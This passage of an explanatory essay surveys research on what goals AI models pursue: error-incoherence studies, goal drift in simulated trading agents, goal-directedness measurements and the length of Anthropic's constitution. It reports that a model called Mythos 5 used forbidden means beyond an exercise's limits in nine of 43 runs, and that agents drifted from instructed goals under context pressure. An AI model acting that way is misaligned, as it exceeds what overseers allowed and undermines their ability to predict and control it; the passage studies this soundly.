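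error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and the variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. Suppose a courier robot should stop 57 metres along a corridor. If it always stops at 60, its average squared error is 9, all from bias. If it stops at 54 half the time and at 60 otherwise, the error is again 9, but all from variance. If it alternates between 57 and 63, the error is 18, with 9 from bias and 9 from variance.

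Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. The three robots score 0, 1 and 0.5. An observer could describe the first robot as pursuing the wrong goal of reaching 60 metres, but no such goal describes the second. For exam questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on answer probabilities.

The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. The same pattern appeared between long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions need more reasoning does not fully explain it. For most models, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share of errors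 that came from variance.

Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

To study the effect of size in a simpler setting, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they improved faster at finding the target than at reaching it reliably. This fits the idea of a correct goal with an unreliable planner, though the researchers had chosen the goal and trained the transformers on examples of pursuing it.

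Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, "it is trying to do the task" would remain the best short description of a model's aim even when the model fails, because no other goal would predict the failures better. A longer statement of the goal wouldn't help, because an overseer would need to know how often the model fails, which only repeated testing can show.

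That conclusion depends on the kind of task. A student who guesses on a hard exam question also gives a different answer each time, even when they understand the aim of the exam. The main measurements all used tasks with a known right answer, and the researchers believe training had not rewarded the models for anything else on these tasks. They expect that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve.

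The test of Mythos 5 combines both kinds of error. The model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, so someone who knew the exact instruction could only have estimated the risk at about one in five. But if those nine runs resembled the earlier incidents, the model was working on the same exercise in all 43, so its goal was consistent and only its willingness to use forbidden means varied.

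### Losing track of the goal

An instruction can also lose its influence during a long task, because a language model doesn't keep its goal separate from the rest of its context. It reads the instruction along with everything else there, including its own earlier actions, and any of that text can affect what it does next.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents in a simulated trading company a goal in their instructions, then exposed them to pressure towards a competing one. All the agents drifted from their original goal to some extent. The best, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up that includes newer models, finds that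 pressure from the context can still make an agent drift from its goal.

Long contexts do not always have this effect. Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions after increasingly long stretches of programming text and found that the models' preferences hardly changed. That text was unrelated to the questions, whereas the trading agents read messages and records that favoured another goal. The content of the context therefore probably matters, as well as its length. An overseer may have to check more than an agent's original instruction to know what it is pursuing after several hours.

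Agents may also keep the right goal but not use their full abilities to pursue it. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for the goal it has been given. They measured those abilities on small subtasks, predicted how well the model would do on a larger task if it used them fully, and compared this with its actual result. If a model can measure a block accurately when that is the whole task, but takes one careless measurement while building a tower, the poor result is due more to a lack of effort than a lack of skill.

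Most of the tested models fell short of full goal-directedness. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouragement in the prompt made only a moderate difference. A correctly stated goal therefore predicts an upper limit on what the model will achieve. How close the model comes to that limit depends on a separate, stable disposition that is not part of the instruction.

### The length of a constitution

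Developers try to shape these dispositions by writing down how they want a model to behave and training it accordingly. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is about 23,000 words long, up from roughly 2,700 in 2023. Its length is a rough measure of how much text developers need to state their intended values. The 2026 constitution is around 2,000 times as long as the instruction about the login test, but only about a millionth of the size of a model with 70 billion parameters.

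The measure is rough because the constitution is written for a reader who already understands a great deal. It gives reasons and often relies on the reader's good judgement instead of a rule. A reader without that understanding would need far more text, as one would expect if human values are complex.

The constitution is also a target for training rather than a record of what the model learned. Developers can use such a text to write and grade training examples, but no step installs it directly as the model's goal. The model may learn the values described, or something else that produced the same answers in training, and in either case it could learn to recite the document. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that training may not produce the character it describes, and the company calls the actions in its October report unintended.

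A model trained to follow a constitution might learn one short rule for pleasing graders, or thousands of separate habits that each fit some part of the constitution, so the length of the constitution does not determine how long a description of what the model learned would be.
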